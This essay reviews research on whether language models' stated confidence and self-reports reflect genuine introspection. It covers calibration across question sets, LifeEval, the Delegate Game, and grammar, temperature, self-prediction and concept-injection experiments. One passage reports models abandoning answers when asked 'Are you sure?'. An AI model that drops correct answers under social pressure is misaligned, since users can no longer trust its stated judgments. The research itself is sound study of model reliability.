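People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have documented this hard-easy effect since the 1970s, and it can arise without any special failure of self-knowledge on hard questions. Suppose a model's mean confidence $c$ on a task depends on its accuracy $a$ in the same way whatever the task is:

$$c = 0.45 + 0.5a$$

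Its overconfidence is then $c - a = 0.45 - 0.5a$. On a task where the model gets 90% right, its mean confidence is also 90%, so it shows no overconfidence. On a task where it gets 50% right, its mean confidence is 70%, or 20 points too high. With perfect accuracy, its mean confidence would be five points too low. The model follows the same rule throughout, but if the first task is trivia and the second is reading letters, the scores could be mistaken for evidence that it can assess its memory better than its judgment.

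The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy. Michael and colleagues explain why this should normally happen. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the model detects it. A model that detects no difference in difficulty and always reports 80% confidence will be overconfident on every task where it scores below 80% and underconfident wherever it scores above.

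Some evidence suggests that models notice little about how hard a question is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, asked models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They recognised the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded. Moran and Whiting found something similar in yes-or-no judgments from 20 models. On both trivia and legal questions, the models broadly agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. But outside the items that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, this shared sense of difficulty had little to do with whether they answered correctly.

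### Six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they committed to a plan of analysis in advance, but they compared easy and hard question sets only after the fact. The table averages their published figures over the 11 models. Occasional one-point discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia, four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
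| Reading passages, four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles, five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| Ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The results on reading passages count against the view that models judge their own reliability best on factual recall. One item asks which of four summaries best describes a scene in which a character named Akira breaks with tradition. Such questions require interpretation, yet the models were underconfident by 12 points on them and overconfident by 10 points on true-or-false trivia. This evidence is limited in two ways. Exam writers design these items so that only one option is defensible, whereas a letter from a colleague isn't written to allow only one interpretation. Michael and colleagues also think the training data probably contained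 answers to the existing question sets, so the models may have seen some of the questions before.

The logic puzzles are better evidence for the difficulty view, because they let us compare models on the same questions. Four of the models found the puzzles easy, averaging 96% accuracy with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy with a mean confidence of 78%. The weaker group was therefore overconfident by 41 points on the same questions where the stronger group was slightly underconfident. The data support the conclusion that models are overconfident about whatever they are bad at, rather than about logic in particular.

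Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The models did about equally well on the science trivia and the reading passages, but their confidence was nine points lower on the passages. They were also slightly more confident on the true-or-false trivia than on the science trivia, even though they made several times as many mistakes on it. Question format may explain their higher confidence on the true-or-false trivia. On the science questions, a model had to divide its probability among four options, so it may have left a little for each of the options it didn't choose. On the true-or-false questions, it gave a single figure for its chosen answer. This is a plausible guess that Michael and colleagues did not test.

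The ready-made answers do not belong on a scale of difficulty, because the researchers supplied them and told each model that they were its own earlier answers. "Accuracy" here is the share of them that were true, which was 52% for every model. A model that spotted every false answer would have a mean confidence of 52%, so a higher average suggests that it believed too many false ones. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% and OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%.

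### Changing difficulty and nothing else

Comparisons between question sets leave a lot uncontrolled, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. They tell a model that, for example, an American man has reached age 25. The model estimates his age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within five years of the truth. They vary the person's sex, the age reached and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

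No real person has to die for the researchers to score the answer. They take the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. If the model guesses 78 with a margin of five years, the sum adds up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve. On average, the best possible guesses would be right 57% of the time and the models' guesses were right 53% of the time, so there was little wrong with the guesses themselves.

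The models were overconfident, however, with a margin of one year, when their mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.56, close to the 0.5 of the invented rule above, and passes from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

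That average combines very different results for chat models and reasoning models. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence kept pace with difficulty and 1 means it did not respond. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with confidence of around 80% however hard the question was. Moving from a task with 90% accuracy to one with 50% would add about 29 points of overconfidence at the chat models' rate, but only seven at the reasoning models' rate. A large gap between facts and judgments in reasoning models would therefore need some other explanation.

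Some reasoning models probably recalled the life tables. Another model, acting as judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses. Sonnet 3.7 still scored just 0.18.

LifeEval is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the difficulty is given in the question. Anyone can see that a margin of one year is harder to hit than a margin of 20, and can lower their confidence without knowing anything about their own abilities. Claude Sonnet 3.7 adjusted well to the margins in LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles, where it would have had to discover for itself that it was struggling, it got 42% right with a mean confidence of 81%. Judging the tone of an ambiguous letter is more like solving the puzzles, because nothing in the letter shows how easy it is to misread. All 11 models also date from 2025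 or earlier, and the differences between the chat and reasoning models give some reason to expect that newer models would not behave like the average of this group.

### Changing how the question is asked

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high-school, college and doctoral level. It too found underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's had in an earlier psychology experiment, though that experiment used different questions.

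In one condition, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and it gave its answers in a separate conversation. On doctoral-level physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error was 65 percentage points when it answered first and 17 when it only estimated. It answered about a quarter of the questions correctly both times. On high-school biology, which was easy for it, the error was 11 points with both procedures. GPT-4o's error on the physics questions fell less, from 32 points to 21.

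A 48-point difference between two ways of asking is larger than most reported gaps between kinds of question. If a study asks for confidence after the answer in one task and before it in another, or asks for one answer at a time in one task and ten in the other, its results are very weak evidence of a difference between facts and judgments themselves.

Grading errors can also create spurious gaps. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. Much of this pattern came from a flaw in the scoring program, which rejected many correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, the relationship weakened on one set of trivia questions and vanished on the other. Answers to judgment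 questions are usually longer and more varied than answers to trivia, so this kind of error ought to affect them more.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids asking models for their confidence. The method comes from animal research in which an animal can decline a trial when it is unsure. A model first answers a set of questions alone, which gives a baseline. It then sees a record of 50 other questions, including which of them a teammate got right. For each new question, the model can answer or hand the question to the teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. A model with some sense of which questions it would get wrong should hand over those in particular.

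An interim report on the project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, tested whether models did better when they chose their questions than they had on the full set. Eight of 11 models did better on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions that require reasoning. Only two did better on SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions. This is the opposite of what you would expect if models had better information about their recall than about their reasoning.

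The two sets also differ in format, however. GPQA offers four options, while SimpleQA requires a short answer from memory. Ackerman made two more versions, removing the options from the GPQA questions and having Claude Opus 4 write plausible wrong options for the SimpleQA ones. Several models that had failed on the SimpleQA questions succeeded when given options, and performance on the GPQA reasoning questions fell substantially without them. Much of the apparent difference between facts and reasoning therefore came from whether the models had to recognise an answer or produce one.

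Two features of the game help to explain this. First, a model's score depends on its willingness to delegate as well as its self-knowledge. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many factual questions, while GPT-4o answered too many itself, and either habit can hide real self-knowledge. Second, models sometimes change their answers between the baseline and the game. A new guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right, but a new guess at an obscure name or date is almost never right.

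The interim report therefore used a different measure, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right at baseline. The differences between the four question sets mostly disappeared on that measure. The full study, which Ackerman presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 17 models and also controls for visible cues such as a question's topic and length. It found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between the two formats (P = 0.08). None of the correlations exceeded 0.3. A second measure, the correlation between models' decisions and how widely their token probabilities had been spread over the options, reached nearly 0.5, again with no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.59).

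The factual and reasoning questions were also about equally hard, which makes this comparison unusually fair. In the multiple-choice versions, average accuracy on the two types differed by 0.1 percentage points, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to have masked an advantage for facts.

Ackerman concludes that models lack people's apparent ability to know at a glance whether they can recall something. The claim about people rests on introspection. Nobody has had people play the game, though Ackerman proposes doing so.

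The Delegate Game found no difference in models, but this does not establish that there is none, particularly when the correlations are so small and vary so much between question sets. The factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found with probes was 0.02 to 0.03 AUC on selected questions, and the Delegate Game could easily miss an effect of that size. Both results could hold if models have slightly better information about their recall but don't use it when deciding what to delegate.

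Models made poor use of the information they had. Nearly 30% of the visible cues that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by five points on GPQA and nine on SimpleQA.

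The game weakens the idea that recall is special, but like the probe experiments it includes no questions of interpretation.

### Confidence measured against skill

Servajean and Servajean come closer to such questions, because the answer key for their positive-or-negative task comes from human judgments. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium this task, the spoken-or-written task, and a third task of judging whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. With 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task, the estimates are fairly precise. The table gives d′, which measures skill at the task, and the M-ratio, the share of the available information that the confidence ratings use.

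| | Positive or negative (human label) | Spoken or written (record) | Missing "the" (record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, d′ | 3.24 | 2.31 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5, M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, d′ | 3.24 | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek, M-ratio | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, d′ | 3.27 | 2.30 | 1.24 |
| Mistral, M-ratio | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so the confidence of all three models reflects only part of the information available to them. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, that share does not differ significantly between tasks. This is clearest for DeepSeek, which is far worse at detecting a missing "the" than at judging sentiment, although its confidence reflects about the same share of the available information on both tasks.

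AUC, which does not correct for skill, varied across tasks for all three models and closely followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9). Mistral's confidence on the spoken-or-written task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on sentiment, but a lower AUC. A reader with only the AUC scores would conclude that self-knowledge varies by task in all three models, which would be wrong for two of them.

Mistral is the exception. Its M-ratio is highest on sentiment, the only one of the three tasks where the answer key records what a person thought. This difference is not in the direction the first view predicts.

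These results are about the best support for the difficulty view, but the sentiment task calls for very little judgment. A d′ of 3.24 corresponds to agreeing with the human label about 94% of the time, which suggests that most of the sentences were plainly positive or negative. The results may not hold for judgments such as whether a colleague is being sarcastic. Three tasks with two options each are also weak evidence for a general claim about judgments.

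Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can stretch the M-ratio to open questions by relabelling each response as correct or incorrect. Cacioli argues that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of results, so that their ratio lands near 1 more or less automatically. The alternative that Cacioli uses takes the information that confidence carries about correctness and divides it by the total uncertainty about correctness:

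$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The result is 0 when confidence gives no information about which answers are right and 1 when confidence alone is enough to tell. Cacioli applied this metric to four small open models, measuring confidence as the average log-probability of each answer's tokens.

The results count against any simple version of the second view. Within a single set of trivia questions, all answered from memory in the same format, confidence was much more informative about some subjects than others. It was least informative about science and technology for all four models. Gemma 2 9B's confidence scored 0.08 on that subject, compared with 0.28 on popular culture, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's scored 0.14, compared with 0.35 on sport. The measure adjusts for the proportion of right answers, though less thoroughly than the M-ratio, so differences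 in accuracy alone are unlikely to explain such a wide spread. The results don't give the first view much support either, because if confidence is this much more informative about some subjects than others, a single comparison between "facts" and "judgments" will depend heavily on which facts the researchers chose.

### Where the correction runs out

Correcting for difficulty requires an answer key or, as in LifeEval, a table of true probabilities. Models may seem less reliable about the tone of letters only because such judgments are harder, but this can't be checked because there is no way to measure how hard they are.

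The uncorrected gap is still the one that affects users. Suppose a model says "90% sure" about 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, both on trivia and on judgments with a recorded answer. It is then equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in both. If it gets 90 of 100 trivia questions right, it will say "90% sure" about 72 right answers and four wrong ones, so 95% of those answers are correct. If it gets 50 of 100 judgments right, it will say "90% sure" about 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so only 67% of those are correct. Its "90% sure" therefore deserves much less trust on judgments than on trivia.

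A user who knew the model's accuracy on each kind of task could make the adjustment. That is feasible for trivia, but with letters from colleagues there may be no way to know how much to subtract.

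## The case that neither kind of self-report is introspection

On the third, sceptical view, a model infers its reports about both its facts and its judgments from the question and the surrounding text. The reports differ in quality because the text contains more clues for one kind than for the other.

Psychologists have long suspected something similar about people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, and Koriat argued in 1997 that people's apparent insight into their own memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity. Singh and colleagues draw on this work to set a standard for language models.

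### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, so a report that someone could reproduce from the input alone does not count. The other is second-order computation, so the report must come from a representation about another of the model's states, such as "I produced that answer by guessing".

Second-order computation requires more than using internal states, since everything a language model does passes through them. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own activations, but nobody would call that introspection. Similarly, if tampering made a model's activations unusually large, a simple circuit could respond to their size by making the words "my activations were altered" more likely. The resulting reports would be accurate and would depend on inside information, but the circuit would be no more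 a self-monitor than the metal strip in a thermostat. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

Other definitions of introspection are less demanding. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) counts any accurate report of an internal state as introspection if that state helped cause the report. Song and colleagues, who supplied the thermometer example, require a process more reliable than any a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. In one philosophical tradition, people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. By that standard, a model that rereads the letter when asked whether it finds the letter sarcastic is doing what people do. Singh and colleagues criticize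 only the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states.

Privileged access matters more than second-order computation to someone deciding whether to trust a model's confidence figure, because without privileged access, another model could have supplied everything in the report.

### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) reported that models could monitor their activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short first-person sentences, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and trained a probe on the model's activations to separate moral violations from innocent acts. They sorted sentences into two groups by the probe's output, showed the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance.

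However, the groups largely match right and wrong conduct, which any reader can see in the sentences. Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still picked out a definite direction in the model's activations, but a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its group. Accuracy dropped almost to the level of always naming the larger group. Ji-An and colleagues had also run a version without moral labels, using the main direction in which the activations varied. In that version, Singh and colleagues matched or beat the model with a classifier that used only the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the network does any processing.

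Singh and colleagues found the same problem with facts. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) had given models prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned, for example by saying that George Auriol worked in London when the recorded answer is Paris. They measured how strongly each answer showed up in the activations, then asked the model to predict which of three bands the strength fell into. Llama 3-70B and Gemma 3-27B were right between 42% and 54% of the time. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, with no sign of a dispute, scored between 48% and 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were relying on how common the names are.

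These re-tests show that the models didn't need to introspect, but they don't show that the models didn't do so. The classifiers for the disputed facts learned from 450 examples, while the models had only 30 in their prompts. The test with shuffled labels is also very hard, because a model has to report a direction that corresponds to nothing useful for it to track, and a person couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either.

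A later experiment applied the same reasoning to models' control over their activations. Ji-An and colleagues had reported that models can shift their activations on request, but their models were free to write different sentences, which itself shifts the activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) instead had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations, with no explanation of what the score measured. The experiment used probes for sentiment, for morality and for whether a statement was true. A few effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across the four models and three datasets. The activations drifted toward positive sentiment even when the scores were random.

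### Grammar as a test of judgment

Whether a sentence is acceptable English is a matter of judgment, and linguists have relied on native speakers' intuitions about it for decades. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked whether a model's stated judgments about grammar reflect the knowledge it uses when it writes. They compared those judgments with the model's own probabilities, so they didn't need to decide which sentences are correct.

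They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, the direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The prompted measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, comes from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with "1" and "2" as possible answers. It is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences. The researchers tried eight wordings of the question.

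If model A introspects, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should track its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ better than it tracks model B's. But this could also happen because A is more similar to itself than to B. A better test uses a B that is nearly identical to A, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. If A's $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ still tracked its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ better than B's, that would be evidence of privileged access.

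Song and colleagues ran this on 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They kept the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. Every model judged grammar better than chance by both methods, so none had failed to understand the question. Yet the correlation between $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-copies or other members of its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. That small advantage reversed once the researchers controlled for how similar each pair of models' probabilities were.

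A follow-up on choosing the next word comes close to keeping the task fixed while varying whether the answer can be checked. Two of its four sets of text came from Wikipedia and news articles, where the original word is on record. The other two were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer. Models showed no special access to their own preferences on any of the four sets.

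This null result has some weaknesses. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might behave differently. The closest comparison, between copies with different starting points, was possible only for OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Keeping only disputed pairs probably lowered the correlations too. The prompts asked about the sentences, not about the model, so a defender of introspection could argue that the models were never asked to introspect.

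It is also unclear what the probabilities represent. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on contrasts of emphasis such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", where the context decides which is right. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time when asked directly, well above the accuracy of its sentence probabilities. Models seldom write capitals or bold type unprompted, which distorts the probabilities. When Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of symbols instead, accuracy from probabilities fell further than accuracy from direct questions. Pasternak suggests that the two methods measure something like production and comprehension. If so, a mismatch would mean that a model uses different knowledge to read than to write, and its judgments could be excellent without being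 reports on its own probabilities.

### The temperature of a crazy sentence

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They treated a correct answer as introspection in their lightweight sense.

Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four GPT and Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, but also varied the request. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The topic was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also reported high temperatures more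 often for the imaginary animals.

The researchers then kept the sentences from the two ends of the range and had every model guess the temperature used to generate each one. Models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models' sentences, and no better than chance on either.

This is a somewhat unfair test of introspection in general, because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model has little to go on except the tokens that come out. But it is a very clear example of a report based on outside cues. The models' reports confidently followed a reasonable rule, that wild text comes from a high temperature, in a case where it was wrong.

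### Models that predict themselves

The best evidence on the other side comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases. Typically, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They also asked whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer by giving it the real task in a separate conversation.

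Untrained models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always naming the most common answer. After training on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4% on kinds of task it had not seen in training. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same examples and had them predict GPT-4o's behaviour, to test whether GPT-4o had merely learned a pattern that any model could learn.

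| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B, giving way to hints or follow-up questions | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicts its own short answers better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't help the other model much either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Models trained to predict themselves were also better at estimating how often they would give each answer, although training had shown them only the most likely one.

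In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that could predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The extra training contained no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from a stored description of the model, they should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

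Singh and colleagues accept this result as privileged access but not as second-order computation. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may internally work out the answer it would give and then read off the second character. Song and colleagues object in their grammar study that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were to begin with. The result might not count at all under a literal reading of the cost-based definition, because an outsider can find out what a model would answer by running it. But the paper that proposes that definition cites Binder and colleagues' work as evidence of privileged access.

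Self-simulation would explain the limits of this ability. Models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their own story, or the length of their response. All of these depend on long outputs, which a model can't simulate in a single step. Interpreting an ambiguous letter usually takes a long output too. The last row of the table is just as discouraging for anyone who relies on a model's judgments. It would be useful to know in advance whether a model will abandon its answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", but the outsider predicted this at least as well as the model itself.

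### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) went further by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. To represent "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the "bread" representation to its activations, and asked what it detected.

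A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named it correctly before the word had appeared in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 managed this on about 20% of trials, with the injection at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought. The injected patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

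In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that the vivid details in successful reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

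Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-report. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its claim about its own intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the transcript.

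Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, does not rely on the model reading its own output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. The experiments make a good case for the first three conditions. The fourth is close to Singh and colleagues' second-order condition, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it.

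Singh and colleagues question what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial was either normal or had a concept injected into the model's activations, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. They used open models because they couldn't test Claude's internals. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on normal trials, but it reported one on 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt and on only 10.9% of those with a real injection.

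Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer didn't solve the problem. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B labeled real injections "injection" 40% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38% of the time. It could partly tell the two apart, since it labeled manipulated prompts "injection" only 17% of the time. The confusion may also be partly due to where the injections were made. Llama's best results came from injections at layer 2 of 80, close to the input, where tampering is probably hardest to distinguish from a strange prompt. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated concept injected over it, so they do partly distinguish thoughts from text.

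Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, grant that models detect injections and test whether they can identify what was injected. They tried 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Its wrong guesses were rarely related to the injected concept, and 74.8% of the 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

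The researchers also tried stopping the injection before the model began its reply. Detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, and right ones usually came later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that continued injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They still call this introspection. But their controls are a reason for caution, because at one of the better settings Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

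When the models denied noticing anything, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" had often risen to between 10 and 1,000 times its normal level in the middle layers, then fallen again near the output. This resembles the probe evidence on facts. A model can evidently carry a signal about its own state that does not appear in its answer.

### What follows for facts and judgments

A report can be accurate and useful without being introspective, as Pasternak's results on emphasis illustrate. But a report built on outside cues should fail when the cues mislead, and an outside observer with the same cues should do as well as the model. Both happened with temperature, and outsiders also did as well as the model on grammar and on giving way under pressure. Similarly, Moran and Whiting found that the average confidence of 20 models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success better than Haiku's own judgments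 did. One exception is the faint private signal that probes find for factual recall, but there is little sign that it affects what models write.

The sceptical view would also explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7 adjusted its confidence to the stated margins in LifeEval but not to the difficulty of logic puzzles. If this view is right, confidence is harder to rate for judgments than for facts, for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. With a factual question, the clues to difficulty are mostly separate from the answer. An obscure name is a sign that recall may fail, but it doesn't suggest any particular date or county. With a letter, a model must rate its confidence using the same words that led it to its interpretation. Suppose the colleague wrote "Brilliant work, as always!" and meant it. A model that reads this as sarcasm will probably be confident as well as wrong, because the cues that misled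 it also look like strong evidence. Asking a second model may not help, since it will see the same cues.

That argument is an inference from experiments on other tasks. A direct test would take questions of fact and judgment with recorded answers, match them for difficulty, and compare each model's confidence in its answers with a second model's estimate of how likely those answers are to be right. The sceptical view predicts that the second model's estimates would be about as accurate as the first model's confidence on both kinds of question. The view that models know their recall best predicts that the second model's estimates would be less accurate on the questions of fact.

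## Stated confidence on judgments that have a recorded answer

Judgments with a recorded answer are the fairest test of whether stated confidence is still informative when a model has to interpret something. On the sceptical view, that confidence should be uninformative when the cues in a text are misleading, and Lee chose three such texts.

### Three answers about happiness

The 17-year-old wrote the most formal of the three exam answers. He called happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations" and wrote that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. The 28-year-old wrote that happiness comes from within, and listed a roof, food and a car among the things she had. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets for an ice hockey team. A reader who assumes that formal writers are older and joking ones are younger will misjudge their ages.

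Lee showed six models all three answers together. Each model had to match each answer to one of the labels "17, male", "28, female" and "45, male", using each label once, and give its confidence in each match. Random matching gets a third of the matches right on average.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
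| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

The accuracy and confidence figures are from the plain version of the task. The correlations also cover three versions that add a sentence of context, and the two smallest correlations are not statistically significant.

The least accurate model was the most confident, while Fable, the most accurate, was less confident than four of the others. Like Model A in the earlier example, GPT-5.6 Sol has an average confidence almost exactly equal to its accuracy, but its confidence in individual matches doesn't help identify which ones are wrong.

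Three models were more confident when they were wrong, but each model's 200 to 400 matches covered only three texts, so this result depends heavily on which text the model was most confident about. If GPT-4o is most confident about the hockey fan and usually gets him wrong, its correlation will be negative however many times Lee repeats the question. Fable's small positive correlation is also hard to interpret. About four-fifths of its errors came from one version, in which Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final and Fable's accuracy fell to 69%. Fable may have been less confident throughout that version, without being less confident in the particular matches it got wrong.

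Confidence also depended on how Lee asked for it. In another version, models divided 100% among the three labels for each text. Lee measured how even the split was using entropy, which is 0 bits when one label gets the full 100% and 1.58 bits when all three get equal shares. DeepSeek averaged 1.11 bits. A model that puts 88% on one label can't exceed 0.65 bits, so DeepSeek was far less confident here than its usual confidence figure suggested. Even so, it gave the true label only 25% on average, less than the 33% from an even split.

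Accuracy fell sharply when Lee removed the three labels and asked for an age. On the 17-year-old's text, Fable fell from 92% to 26%, Gemini from 71% to 33% and Sol from 50% to 17%. The other three models were never right in 42 attempts each. Stricter marking explains part of this, because models had to give an age within three years of 17 or a range that included 17. A model that guessed 22 would probably choose the right label but fail the open version. Still, people who ask a chatbot about the author of a text seldom supply three options, so the labelled version overstates how well models would do the task for a user.

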